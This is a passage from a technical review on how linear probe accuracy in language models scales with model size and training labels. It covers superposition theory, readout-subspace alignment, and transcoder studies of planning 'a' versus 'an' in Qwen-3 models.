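| Labels | 0.5B | 7B | 14B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

With 32 labels, model size appears to make little difference. With 1,000 labels, the error is 0.44 in the smallest model and about 0.19 in the largest. That gap of 0.26 is more than twice the gap with a million labels, but much of it arises because the smaller model's probe is still far from the lowest error it can reach. The fitted law is also off by as much as 0.115. It overestimates the error of the 72-billion-parameter model, which reached 0.15 with 790 labels.

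The fall in $D_0$ is also evidence about the models. CC++ has 21,504 weights on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 655,360 on the largest. A probe with thirty times as many weights would normally need more examples, but CC++ needed far fewer on the largest model. The extra weights therefore can't by themselves explain its advantage, and the distinction between true and false must be easier to find in the larger model.

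### How the slope varies

The same form of law fits all six tasks, with different constants. For CC++ on Qwen2.5, the slopes are:

| Task | What the probe has to detect | $\alpha$ | Error is multiplied at each doubling by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | A request for something harmful | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Sycophancy | An assistant agreeing with a false claim | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Truth | A false statement | 0.22 | 0.86 |
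| Jailbreak | A harmful request inside text written to make a model comply | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Prompt injection | A harmful request hidden in data that an AI agent reads | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| Policy violation | A text that breaks the policy clause shown with it | 0.16 | 0.89 |

The general harm, jailbreak and prompt injection tasks use largely the same requests, but the slope for bare requests is about twice the slope for wrapped ones. In a fifth of the jailbreak examples, the request is also written in a simple code, such as one that shifts each letter. The slope therefore depends partly on how difficult the surrounding text makes the task, not only on how strongly a model represents harm.

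Model families differ just as much. On the truth task, $\alpha$ is 0.41 in Qwen3.5, 0.34 in Gemma-4, 0.22 in Qwen2.5, 0.17 in OLMo-3 and 0.10 in Ministral-3. The last two slopes are uncertain because they cover narrow size ranges (OLMo-3 has only two sizes). The steep slopes of Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 are harder to explain by size range alone, because no run of Qwen2.5 models over a similar range gave values as high. Policy violation in Gemma-4 has the flattest slope of all 30 results, with an $\alpha$ of 0.04, so doubling model size removes less than 3% of the error. Wu and Wei suspect that the policy labels, which mix human votes with judgements by language models, are noisier than the others. Wrong labels in the test data would give even a perfect probe some error at every model size.

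Probe error seems to depend more on a model's width than on its depth. Three pairs of models in the study have the same number of layers but different sizes, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, which both have 28. Averaged over the three pairs and six tasks, the error of CC++ in the larger model was about 0.70 times that in the smaller one, as the size law predicts from the parameter counts. As a single predictor of a left-out model's error, the number of layers also did worse than either width or the parameter count. So the fall in error doesn't depend on extra layers, and is poor evidence that larger models carry out longer chains of computation.

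### Other results that rise with size

Wu and Wei compare their size law with an earlier example, the probes for place and time that Gurnee and Tegmark ran on Llama-2 in 2023. Those probes depend on factual knowledge, so a larger model may do better simply because it has learned more facts.

Nordby, Pais and Parrack (2026), in *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling*, tested deception probes on 12 models with 0.5 to 176 billion parameters. The AUROC rose by about 5% for each tenfold increase in size, and its correlation with size was 0.81. If 5% means 0.05 of AUROC, the gain is close to what the truth law gives for Qwen2.5, which is 0.07 from 0.5 to 5 billion parameters and 0.04 from 7 to 70 billion. The gain per tenfold increase can't stay constant for long because the AUROC would soon pass 1, a problem that a power law in the error avoids.

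Nordby and colleagues also found that the direction for deception turns gradually from layer to layer, so a probe on a single layer can miss much of the information. Combining probes from several layers raised the AUROC by 29% on one test and by 78% on another. Wu and Wei found that, with a million labels, CC++ beat the last-token probe on the truth task by 0.08 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, but by less than 0.005 in the two largest. Information about truth thus seems to be spread over layers and tokens in the small model, while in the large ones nearly all of it can be read from a single layer at the last token. In a study that uses only a last-token probe, this change of location will look like a stronger feature.

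*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* reports that model size accounted for 59% of the variation between models in how often probes succeeded at the end of a sentence, and 51.5% at the word where the sentence became ungrammatical.

Li and Kim also tested the probe on pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical, and compared it with choosing the sentence to which the model assigned the higher probability. In small models, the probabilities identified the grammatical sentence more often than the probe did, by up to 13.4 percentage points. In large models, the probe tended to do better, by up to 6.9 points. The probe's accuracy therefore improved more with model size than the accuracy of the probabilities did, as one would expect if larger models put some of their capacity into clearer features.

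But Li and Kim probed only the last hidden layer, which may have made the trend steeper. On the truth task, Wu and Wei found that using the best layer instead of the last one lowered the error by 0.084 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and by 0.018 in the largest. If the same is true of grammar, probing only the last layer overstates the error more in small models than in large ones.

Choosing the best layer can create the opposite problem. Deeper models have more layers to choose from, so picking the highest score on the test data tends to favour them. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which reports a signal that grows with scale, probed twelve layers in every model and used one part of the data to choose the layer and another to test it. Taking the highest test score would have overstated accuracy by at most 0.019, and for most tasks the overstatement didn't grow with depth.

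### A rise that depends on the measure

In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) tested whether a model's activations show, before it answers, that it will recall a fact correctly. They gave models the start of statements about footballers, films, cities and songs, such as "The director of the movie Inception is". They labelled a fact as known if most tokens of the right answer were among the model's 500 most likely predictions, and as forgotten if most were in the least likely 30% of the vocabulary. They then used a linear probe to predict the label from the activations at the last token before the answer. The baseline in this table is roughly the score from always guessing the more common label.

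| Model | Accuracy | Baseline | Gain over baseline | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.000 | 0.551 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.831 | 0.803 | 0.028 | 0.842 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.827 | 0.746 | 0.081 | 0.857 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.794 | 0.674 | 0.120 | 0.846 |

The gain over the baseline rises at every step because the baseline falls, and the accuracy itself is lowest in the largest model. Larger models recall more of the facts, so the two labels are more evenly balanced and always guessing "forgotten" is right less often. Tamoyan and colleagues take the rising gain to mean that larger models represent the signal more robustly, but AUROC, which doesn't depend on the balance of labels, is flat from 1.4 billion parameters upwards. The two measures also diverge for the two Gemma 2 models, where the larger one has a slightly higher AUROC (0.903 against 0.896) but a smaller gain (0.265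 against 0.311).

The paper concludes that the signal appears only once a model reaches some minimum size, and that its strength is not proportional to size after that. This conclusion fits the AUROC better. Each model also has its own set of known and forgotten facts, so the probes at different sizes are not tested on quite the same ones.

### More facts or a stronger representation of truth

A truth probe can be more accurate on a larger model because that model has learned more facts, even if it represents truth in the same way. If a model never learned whether Bruce Darnell served in the Army or the Marines, no probe can recover the answer from it.

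A simple calculation gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose a model knows a fraction $k$ of the facts in the test. Suppose also that the probe gives every true statement the model knows about a high score, every false one a low score, and all remaining statements the same score in the middle. A random true statement then outscores a random false one unless the model knows neither fact, in which case they tie. A tie counts as half an error, so

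$$E = \frac{(1-k)^2}{2}$$

An error of 0.18 corresponds to $k = 0.40$, and an error of 0.056 to $k = 0.67$. If the 0.5-billion-parameter model had learned 40% of the facts and the 72-billion-parameter model 67%, that difference alone would produce the whole fall in error, even if the truth direction were equally good in both.

Two of Wu and Wei's side results fit this explanation. The first comes from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B has about 35 billion parameters, uses 3 billion per token, and had a truth error of 0.044. The law for ordinary Qwen3.5 models predicts 0.028 for 35 billion parameters and 0.089 for 3 billion, so on a logarithmic scale the measured error is closer to the prediction for the model's total size. A Gemma-4 mixture-of-experts model showed the same pattern. Total size limits how much a model can store,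 while the number of parameters in use limits how much it can compute per token. The results therefore suggest that truth error depends more on storage than on computation, but they come from only two models.

Longer training also lowers the error at a fixed size. In OLMo-3 7B, the truth error fell from 0.286 early in training to 0.151 at the end of the first stage and 0.105 at the end of the second. The 32-billion-parameter model had an error of 0.103 at the end of its first stage, so further training brought the smaller model about level with one more than four times its size. Training adds no capacity, but it teaches a model facts, among other things.

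Stored facts do not seem to be the only cause of the fall, because general harm requires few of them and still has one of the steepest slopes. Its law gives an error of about 0.07 at 0.5 billion parameters and 0.01 at 72 billion. One pair asks which printer "turns out passable twenty pound notes at home", and the harmless version replaces "twenty pound" with "stage money". Recognizing the difference requires some general knowledge, but nothing obscure. Grammar requires even less factual knowledge, and its probes also improve with size.

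In the sycophancy task, Wu and Wei tried to hold knowledge constant by keeping only the facts for which the instruction-tuned version of the smallest Qwen2.5 model answered yes to the true statement and no to the false one. They expected larger models to know these facts as well. Probe error still fell as models grew, about twice as steeply as on the truth task. This would be strong evidence for clearer features if the smallest model really knew every remaining fact, but it may have answered some correctly by luck. Roughly one in eight pairs of statements passed (71,708 of about 576,000). A model that answered at random and said yes 85% of the time would pass about as many, since $0.85 \times 0.15 \approx 0.13$. The smallest model does better than guessing on the truth task, so it does know some of the remaining facts.

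With 100,000 labels, the truth error in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models was 0.60 to 0.87 times the error in base models of the same size. Instruction tuning probably adds few facts about people's military service or marriages, so the improvement more likely comes from how the model represents facts it had already learned, or from where it puts that information. The probe reads a token that marks the start of the assistant's reply, and tuning may cause the model to gather information there.

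Stored facts therefore explain part of the fall in probe error on the truth task, but something else must explain the fall on general harm and grammar. A larger model may recognise the meaning of more requests, just as it knows more facts, without representing harm more strongly in the requests that a small model already understands. AUROC does not distinguish this broader understanding from a stronger feature. A researcher could do so by selecting the examples that the small model's probe already classifies with confidence and testing whether the large model separates those more clearly, relative to the noise in its activations.

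### Which flat results this can explain

The personality result is the best candidate. Its probes reached high accuracy after training on 59 statements, much as the probes on the easy public datasets did after 32 labels. If error fell with model size at the truth task's slope, the largest size increase in the personality study, a factor of 3.5, would multiply the error by 0.76. That would turn 12 mistakes in 60 statements into 9, a difference that chance could easily hide. This estimate is rough because the law describes AUROC, not accuracy.

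Some of Cho and colleagues' results on correct and incorrect answers also look less flat when expressed as errors. Within TruthfulQA, the small rise in AUROC from Qwen2-1.5B to Qwen2-7B is a fall in error of about a fifth. The Llama models fit less well, because switching from AUROC to error makes the differences between them look larger, but their errors still don't follow the order of model size.

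The ceiling can't explain the plateau in the Pythia binding experiments, where accuracy stayed between 0.65 and 0.71 and had room to rise. Error that falls slowly as models grow could explain it. If the error started at 0.35 in the 1-billion-parameter model and fell as slowly as the truth error does in Ministral-3, the 6.9-billion-parameter model would have an accuracy of about 0.71, still within the observed range. But a power law doesn't describe the abrupt threshold below the plateau.

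Manek's results on evaluation awareness are further from what these laws predict. Peak AUROC in Gemma 2 fell as the models grew and was well below the ceiling at every size. Manek had few labels, but a shortage of labels is also an unlikely explanation. According to the label law, a shortage holds back smaller models most, so it should have made the larger ones look better by comparison.

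## What a wider model does to its features

The probe error Wu and Wei measured fell with model size even between models with the same number of layers, so added width seems to be enough to make some features easier to read. The theory of superposition could explain this, because it predicts that features interfere with one another less as the hidden state gets wider.

### How features share a hidden state

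Suppose that each feature $j$ has a direction $f_j$ of length 1, and that a text activates it with strength $a_j$, which is zero for most features. The hidden state is then the sum

$$h = \sum_j a_j f_j$$

To read feature $i$, a later layer or a probe can take the dot product of $h$ with $f_i$:

$$f_i \cdot h = a_i + \sum_{j \ne i} a_j \,(f_j \cdot f_i)$$

The first term is the feature's true strength. The rest is interference from the other active features, each contributing in proportion to its overlap with $f_i$.

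If all the directions were at right angles, every overlap would be zero and the reading would be exact. But a hidden state of width $d$ can hold only $d$ such directions. The smallest Pythia model has a width of 512 and a vocabulary of about fifty thousand tokens, and it also has to represent things more complex than tokens. It must either leave most features out or let their directions overlap. Overlapping works because few features are active at once. French and Python code seldom occur in the same sentence, so an overlap between their directions rarely does harm.

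We can find the typical overlap between two random directions by rotating the space until the first lies along the first axis. The overlap is then the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same average, $1/d$, so the typical (root-mean-square) overlap is $1/\sqrt{d}$. Making a model four times as wide therefore halves the typical overlap, for example from $1/32$ (about 0.031) at width 1,024 to $1/64$ (about 0.016) at width 4,096.

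Interference also grows with the number of active features. If $k$ others are active at strength 1 and their overlaps have random signs, their typical total interference is $\sqrt{k/d}$ at width $d$. With 50 others active, a feature of strength 1 reads as roughly 1 ± 0.22 at width 1,024 and 1 ± 0.11 at width 4,096.

The wide model could instead use its added width to have more features active at once. By the same formula, its interference would still be 0.22 with 200 other features active. It would then represent more about each text without representing any one feature more clearly. The geometry alone doesn't determine whether a wider model will learn cleaner features or more of them.

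### A toy model of width and loss

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied how much interference costs a model. The three MIT researchers adapted a toy model from the AI company Anthropic, which has no layers and doesn't predict text. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ features (10,240 in one set of experiments). Feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i$, and an active feature has a random strength between 0 and 2. The model compresses the list into $m$ numbers, where $m$ is its width, and then tries to reconstruct it:

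$$h = W^\top x \qquad y = \text{ReLU}(Wh + b)$$

Row $i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction for feature $i$, $b$ is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the average squared difference between $y$ and $x$.

Weight decay, a training setting, controlled the amount of superposition in these experiments. A positive value shrinks the rows of $W$, so rare features lose their directions. A negative value pushes every row towards length 1, so all features keep their directions, which have to overlap.

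With weak superposition, the model represents the most common features cleanly and drops the others. The average squared strength of an active feature is 4/3, so the loss is about $\frac{4}{3}\sum p_i$, summed over the dropped features. How fast the loss falls with width $m$ depends on the data. If the frequency $p_i$ of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the loss ideally falls as $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$. At $\alpha = 1.2$, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%.

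With strong superposition, no feature is missing and the error comes from the overlaps. The loss counts squared errors, and a squared overlap is typically $1/m$, so the loss is proportional to $1/m$ and doubling the width halves it. Liu and colleagues found nearly this relation for three very different frequency distributions. When they varied $\alpha$, the loss fell roughly as $m^{-\alpha_m}$ with

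$$\alpha_m \approx \max\{1,\; 2(\alpha - 1)\}$$

so the exponent rose above 1 only when $\alpha$ was above about 1.5. Token frequencies in natural language have an $\alpha$ close to 1.

A cleverer arrangement of the directions could not reduce the overlaps much. For $\nu$ directions in $m$ dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

$$\kappa = \sqrt{\frac{\nu - m}{m(\nu - 1)}}$$

With 50,000 directions, $\kappa$ is 0.031 at width 1,024 and 0.015 at width 4,096, almost the same as the typical overlap of random directions. Training can still avoid pairs that overlap far more than average. At most $m(m+1)/2$ directions can all stay at the minimum $\kappa$, which is about 525,000 at width 1,024 and 8.4 million at width 4,096. In the toy model, the number of strongly represented features was close to $m^2/2$ until it reached the number of features in the data.

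### The test on real models

To test the theory on language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. Its direction is its row in the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final hidden state into a score for every token. In four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as $1/m$. The researchers then fitted the models' loss with

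$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha_m}} + L_0$$

where $L_0$ is the part that doesn't depend on width, such as the real unpredictability of text. They estimated $\alpha_m$ at 0.91 ± 0.04, which means that doubling the width removes about 47% of the first term. Published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models imply a similar value. Their loss falls as the parameter count to the power −0.35, and their parameter count grows as the width to the power 2.52, so $\alpha_m$ is about 0.88.

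The overlaps are weaker evidence than the exponent, because random rows would also have squared overlaps of $1/m$. They show that the tokens are in superposition, but not whether interference causes much of the loss. The exponent doesn't isolate the effect of width, because these families become deeper as they become wider. Liu and colleagues write the removable loss as a sum of two terms, one for width and one for depth, and expect the two to be about equal in well-proportioned models. We would therefore measure an exponent near 1 even if half the improvement came from added layers. Training models of different widths at a fixed depth would be a better test.

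The toy model also has a fixed number of features, so extra width can only help it represent those, but a language model can learn new ones. The account therefore predicts that added width makes existing features cleaner as long as the number of active features doesn't grow in proportion. The measurements on real models cover only tokens at the output, so they don't show whether this happens to features in the middle layers, such as those for French or truth.

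The law must stop holding when there are as many dimensions as directions, because $\kappa$ is then zero. According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, the researchers put this point where the width equals the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of fifty thousand tokens, that is about twelve times the width of Pythia-6.9B. If more abstract features also need separate directions, some interference would remain at that width. In practice, depth may become the constraint first. Liu and colleagues note that developers going from 70 to 700 billion parameters have mostly added layers, and they regard further widening as possible but inefficient.

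### Features that need fewer neurons

Two years earlier, Gurnee and colleagues had looked for superposition among the neurons of Pythia models. They used sparse probes to detect features from at most $k$ neurons, lowering $k$ in steps from 256 to 1. If a probe still works at $k = 1$, one neuron is enough to detect the feature, but if it works only at larger $k$, the feature is distributed over several.

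The researchers found superposition in compound words such as "social security". In one layer, three neurons each responded to this phrase but also to many unrelated ones, so none reliably detected it alone. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they tried. They found such neurons for all 21 compounds they tested. The weights also suggested that superposition is much more common in the first quarter of the layers than in later ones.

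A feature that takes several neurons to detect is not necessarily in superposition. A model might detect a living female footballer by combining one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football, each with a single clear meaning. A probe for the combined category would need all three neurons.

On average, features needed fewer neurons in larger models, as would be expected if larger models had less interference between neurons. Representations of programming languages became sparser with size, but those of parts of speech and compound words did not, and the smallest models had the sparsest representations of some of the simplest properties of the text. When a feature splits into finer ones, a probe for the original feature needs more neurons.

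Gurnee and colleagues explain the unchanged features with the quantization hypothesis, which holds that models learn features in order of how much each reduces the loss. A small model would then already have the common features, and a larger one would add rarer ones. Liu and colleagues classify such theories as weak superposition, where a feature is either represented without interference or absent, and argue that language models are in strong superposition. Both views can be partly right, because a model may give every token a direction at the output and still have no representation of an obscure fact.

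### Whether hidden states are arranged for prediction

Added width may also affect how hidden states relate to the model's output. Xu, in *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, introduced a metric for this in 2026 called Subspace PGA. It uses the readout subspace, the part of the hidden space from which the unembedding produces token scores. For a given layer, the metric measures how well the pattern of distances between hidden states aligns with this subspace. It does the same for random subspaces of equal size and expresses the difference as a z-score:

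$$z = \frac{s_{\text{readout}} - \bar{s}_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $s$ is the alignment, $\bar{s}_{\text{random}}$ is its average over the random subspaces and $\sigma_{\text{random}}$ is its standard deviation. A $z$ of zero means the readout subspace fits the distances no better than a random one. Roughly, a high $z$ means that hidden states leading to similar predictions lie close together.

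Xu measured seven Pythia models and three models from other families. The highest $z$ in the intermediate layers was between 9 and 24, far above chance. In the late layers, the alignment faded during training in Pythia models up to width 1,024, even as the loss continued to fall, but remained in models of width 2,048 and above.

| Pythia model | Layers | Width | Typical random overlap | Alignment in late layers |
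|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 0.044 | Fades |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 0.036 | Fades |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 0.031 | Fades |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 0.022 | Stays |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 0.022 | Stays |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 0.020 | Stays |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 0.016 | Stays |

Depth doesn't explain the division. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B both have 24 layers but behave differently, and Pythia-1B keeps the alignment with only 16. But the wider models also have more parameters, so the comparison can't separate width from total size. Pythia has no model between widths 1,024 and 2,048, so the change could be gradual or abrupt. The threshold in the in-context binding experiments also fell between 410 million and a billion parameters. The two may have a common cause, but the binding probes read a middle layer, whereas the alignment weakens in late layers.

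Xu attributes the fading to a capacity trade-off. In the small models, the few directions along which hidden states differ most move away from the readout subspace during training. The idea seems to be that a narrow model has too few dimensions for everything its late layers represent, so it uses some of its largest directions for purposes unrelated to the next token. A wide model has enough dimensions for those purposes as well as for predicting the next token.

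A few directions can have such a large effect because a squared distance is a sum over all directions. Suppose hidden states have a variance of 1 along each of 1,000 directions and 9,000 along one more. That one direction accounts for 90% of the average squared distance. If it turns away from the readout subspace, the distances will seem to have little to do with prediction, even though the other 1,000 directions are unchanged. Xu found that removing the dominant directions restored the alignment, and concluded that they mask the predictive structure without destroying it.

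This makes it doubtful that the small models lose anything they need. If the structure is still there and the dominant directions barely affect the unembedding's output, predictions can keep improving, as they did. One could test this by turning those directions back towards the readout subspace and measuring the loss. A fall in loss would show that the small models had lost something they need.

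### What later work has found

Xu has since rewritten the preprint as *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026), which gives a reason to distrust distances as a measure of what matters for prediction. In Xu's example, a model completing "She poured the milk into the ___" gives "cup" and "glass" half the probability each. Raising one score by $\epsilon$ and lowering the other by $\epsilon$ moves the scores by a squared distance of $2\epsilon^2$ and changes the prediction by about $\epsilon^2/2$. The same adjustment to two very unlikely tokens moves the scores by the same distance but has almost no effect on the prediction.

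Xu sorted the directions of the final hidden state by how strongly the unembedding amplifies them and took the weakest 5%. Replacing a text's component in those directions with its average moved the scores less than random changes of equal length, but it changed the prediction and the loss several times as much as the random changes did, on average, in all ten models tested. The weakest directions contain a large share of the difference between the two most probable tokens. Xu also replaced this component with one from another text, for which the model's first choice was the original text's second choice. Almost every model then shifted towards that second choice more than it did after random replacements.

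The effect shows that two hidden states can be close together and still produce different predictions, so a metric based on distances can miss organisation that affects the model's predictions. It appears in all seven Pythia sizes, so it is not evidence of a division between narrow and wide models. Xu tested only the final hidden state, and whether earlier layers behave the same way is unknown.

Information can also be well organised in directions that have no direct effect on the output. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) examined a 22-dimensional subspace that carries numbers from 0 to 99 and affects the model's arithmetic. Nine of its dimensions account for all of its direct influence on the scores of the ten digits. The numbers still formed an orderly arrangement in the other 13, which have essentially no direct influence. Low alignment with the output is therefore weak evidence that a model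 lacks a feature.

*Capacity without Access* reports something similar about whole layers. Intermediate layers represent a wide variety of features but project only weakly onto the subspace relevant to the output. This is compatible with Xu's high $z$ in those layers, because $z$ compares the readout subspace with random ones and can be high even if only a small part of the hidden state lies in the readout subspace.

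It is uncertain how far the division by width extends beyond Pythia. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measured how closely the distances between tokens in a prompt resemble distances along the branches of a tree. The number of parameters predicted this resemblance only weakly. The effect of size differed between general and mathematical models and between types of text, and most of it occurred in the first few layers and those near the end. Resemblance to a tree is a different property from alignment with the output, but these results are a reason not to generalise from one model family or one layer.

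Training also changes the geometry in ways that don't show up in the loss. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked how many dimensions the hidden states effectively occupy in OLMo models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion, and found the same sequence of three phases in all of them. Because both small and large models go through these phases, comparing them at a single checkpoint could confuse a difference in size with a difference in training progress. Xu reports that measures of this kind do not detect the fading in small models.

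### What a probe would detect

Whether a probe can detect that a feature has become cleaner depends on how clean the feature already was. For the earlier example of a feature of strength 1 that competes with $k$ others, if the interference is roughly normal, the probe's AUROC is $\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{d/2k}\right)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Other active features | AUROC at width 1,024 | AUROC at width 4,096 |
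|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 |
| 500 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The interference halves in both rows, but the AUROC hardly changes in the upper row and rises steeply in the lower one. So when the AUROC stays flat near its maximum, as it does for personality traits, the feature's interference may still have halved.

The plateau in the binding experiments is harder to explain if wider models have cleaner features. Pythia-6.9B is twice as wide as Pythia-1B, so interference should fall by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. For a choice among six candidates with equal and independent noise, that would raise an accuracy of 0.65 to about 0.8, well above the highest measured accuracy of 0.71. Either something other than interference limited the probe, or the larger model used its extra width for other features.

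The truth probes improved with size, but less than this calculation would suggest. The largest Qwen2.5 model is about nine times as wide as the smallest. If interference were the only source of error and the number of active features stayed the same, an error of 0.18 would fall to about 0.003. Wu and Wei measured 0.056. Most of the remaining error more likely comes from facts that the model never learned.

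A probe is even less suited to detecting whether a feature has become better aligned with the output. Suppose that training stretches, shrinks and turns the hidden states of a layer, so that each $h$ becomes $Ah$ for some invertible matrix $A$. The distances between hidden states can change completely. But a probe with weights $w$ on the old states has an exact counterpart on the new ones, because

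$$(A^{-\top} w) \cdot (A h) = w \cdot h$$

The best possible linear probe therefore has the same accuracy before and after the change in geometry. In Xu's small models, it could assign almost no weight to the dominant directions and read whatever those directions mask. A probe trained on few labels may not find the right weights, so the change could lower its accuracy. Comparing probes trained on different numbers of labels is more likely to reveal the change than reporting only the final accuracy.

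The separation between clear examples, relative to the noise, has no maximum, so comparing it between models would reveal a cleaner feature even when scores are near the ceiling. Measuring the feature's alignment with the output also requires an intervention, such as changing the feature in both models by an amount typical of natural text and comparing how far their predictions shift.

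## Planning a word in advance: information present and information used

A model has to take account of a word it hasn't written yet when it chooses between "a" and "an" or writes a line of verse that ends in a given rhyme. Researchers can look for that word in the activations, then change those activations to test whether the model uses it. Two studies from 2026 did this in model families that span several sizes, and found that the information and its use do not always appear together.

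Both studies follow up a result from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the new line ended in "a powerful habit", so the intervention changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. But the evidence was a few examples from one proprietary model, so it couldn't show how planning depends on model size.

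### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for what they call latent planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word some tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word.

Their example of forward planning alone is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent Austin as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so the model doesn't need to plan backward. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", by contrast, the right article depends on the noun that follows it.

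Being able to read a future word from the activations satisfies neither condition. A probe could predict the later output of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, although counting takes no planning. Hanna and Ameisen also found a less artificial case. They asked models to continue a children's story with one sentence that introduces a new animal, and trained a small probe to predict which of four animals it would be from the last token of the prompt. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was close to 0.6 out of a maximum of 1.

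The researchers then replaced the activations at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they patched, the story switched to the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal stayed the same. The probe may have picked up the story's setting, which makes some animals more likely than others. The model can get the setting again from earlier tokens when it reaches the animal, so it can choose one without planning ahead. The words before the animal also did little to set up a particular one. For example, one sentence introduced "a small, curious fox", but many other animals could be small and curious.

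### Transcoders and feature circuits

To find representations that might serve as plans, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that learns to reproduce the output of one of the model's MLPs from that MLP's input. For an input $h$, it computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \tilde{m} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, and $\tilde{m}$ approximates the MLP's real output. Training penalises activity in $z$ as well as errors in $\tilde{m}$, so most features are zero on any token. The Qwen-3 transcoders have 163,840 features in each layer, while even the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model has a width of only 5,120. With so many features, each can ideally respond to a single concept. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most and checking which output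 tokens it makes more likely.

A feature circuit is a graph of how the active features influence one another, and finally the output, on one prompt. To calculate it, the method holds fixed which tokens each attention head attends to, along with the factors that rescale the hidden state between layers. Only linear steps then remain between one feature and the next. Within a single token, the direct effect of an earlier feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is

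$$z_s \,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

where $d_s$ is the direction that $s$ adds to the residual stream and $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads. If $s$ has an activation of 4 and the dot product is 0.5, then $s$ adds 2 to the input of $t$. Effects from one token to another pass through attention and follow the same principle. A circuit can therefore trace what information moved between two tokens, but it can't explain why a head attended to one token and ignored another.

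### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen tested five instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. Each prompt began with a completed example, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", and ended just before the article in the next sentence. The right article was "a" in 353 cases and "an" in 105. A model that always answered "a" would be right 77% of the time, so the researchers measured recall, the share of cases the model got right, separately for each article.

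All five models had a recall above 0.8 for "a", but the results for "an" depended on model size. The table also gives the number of active planning features, which are features for the noun the model should go on to write.

| Qwen-3 models | Recall of "an" | Active planning features when "an" is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Zero: they always choose "a" | Very few |
| 4B and 8B | In between, rising with size | Many when the model chooses correctly, far fewer when it doesn't |
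| 14B | Above 0.8 | Many, and only slightly fewer when it chooses wrongly |

In the 14-billion-parameter model's circuit for the accountant prompt, features for accounting are active at the word "is". They activate features that make "accountant" more likely, and these activate features that make "an" more likely. The accounting features aren't specific to planning and seem simply to represent the word.

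To test whether the models used these features, the researchers selected them by an automatic rule. A feature had to be active at the last token of the prompt and either raise the score of the planned noun or have that noun appear in at least five of the ten texts that most activated the feature. The rule doesn't consider the article, so any effect on the article isn't a result of how they chose the features.

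On examples that a model had got right, setting the planning features to zero lowered the probability of "an" but hardly affected "a". On examples that it had got wrong, multiplying their activations by five greatly raised the probability of "an" but barely changed "a". This is probably because "a" is the default, which a model can choose without knowing the noun. Multiplying the activations of the same number of randomly chosen active features didn't help, and setting random features to zero only occasionally did harm.

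Hanna and Ameisen also tested a simpler explanation, that the direction for "accountant" happens to point partly towards "an" in the output, so that boosting it raises both. They repeated the interventions while holding all other features fixed, which leaves only the direct effect on the output. Removing the planning features then did much less damage, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped, so most of the effect must pass through later features, such as those for saying "an".

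Boosting the features also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. These models often chose the wrong article, but they already had a connection from the noun to the article that a stronger signal could activate. So a usable representation can exist before a model reliably carries out the computation that uses it. However, five times the usual activation is far outside the normal range, so the result shows that the connection exists but doesn't show how much it contributes in ordinary use.

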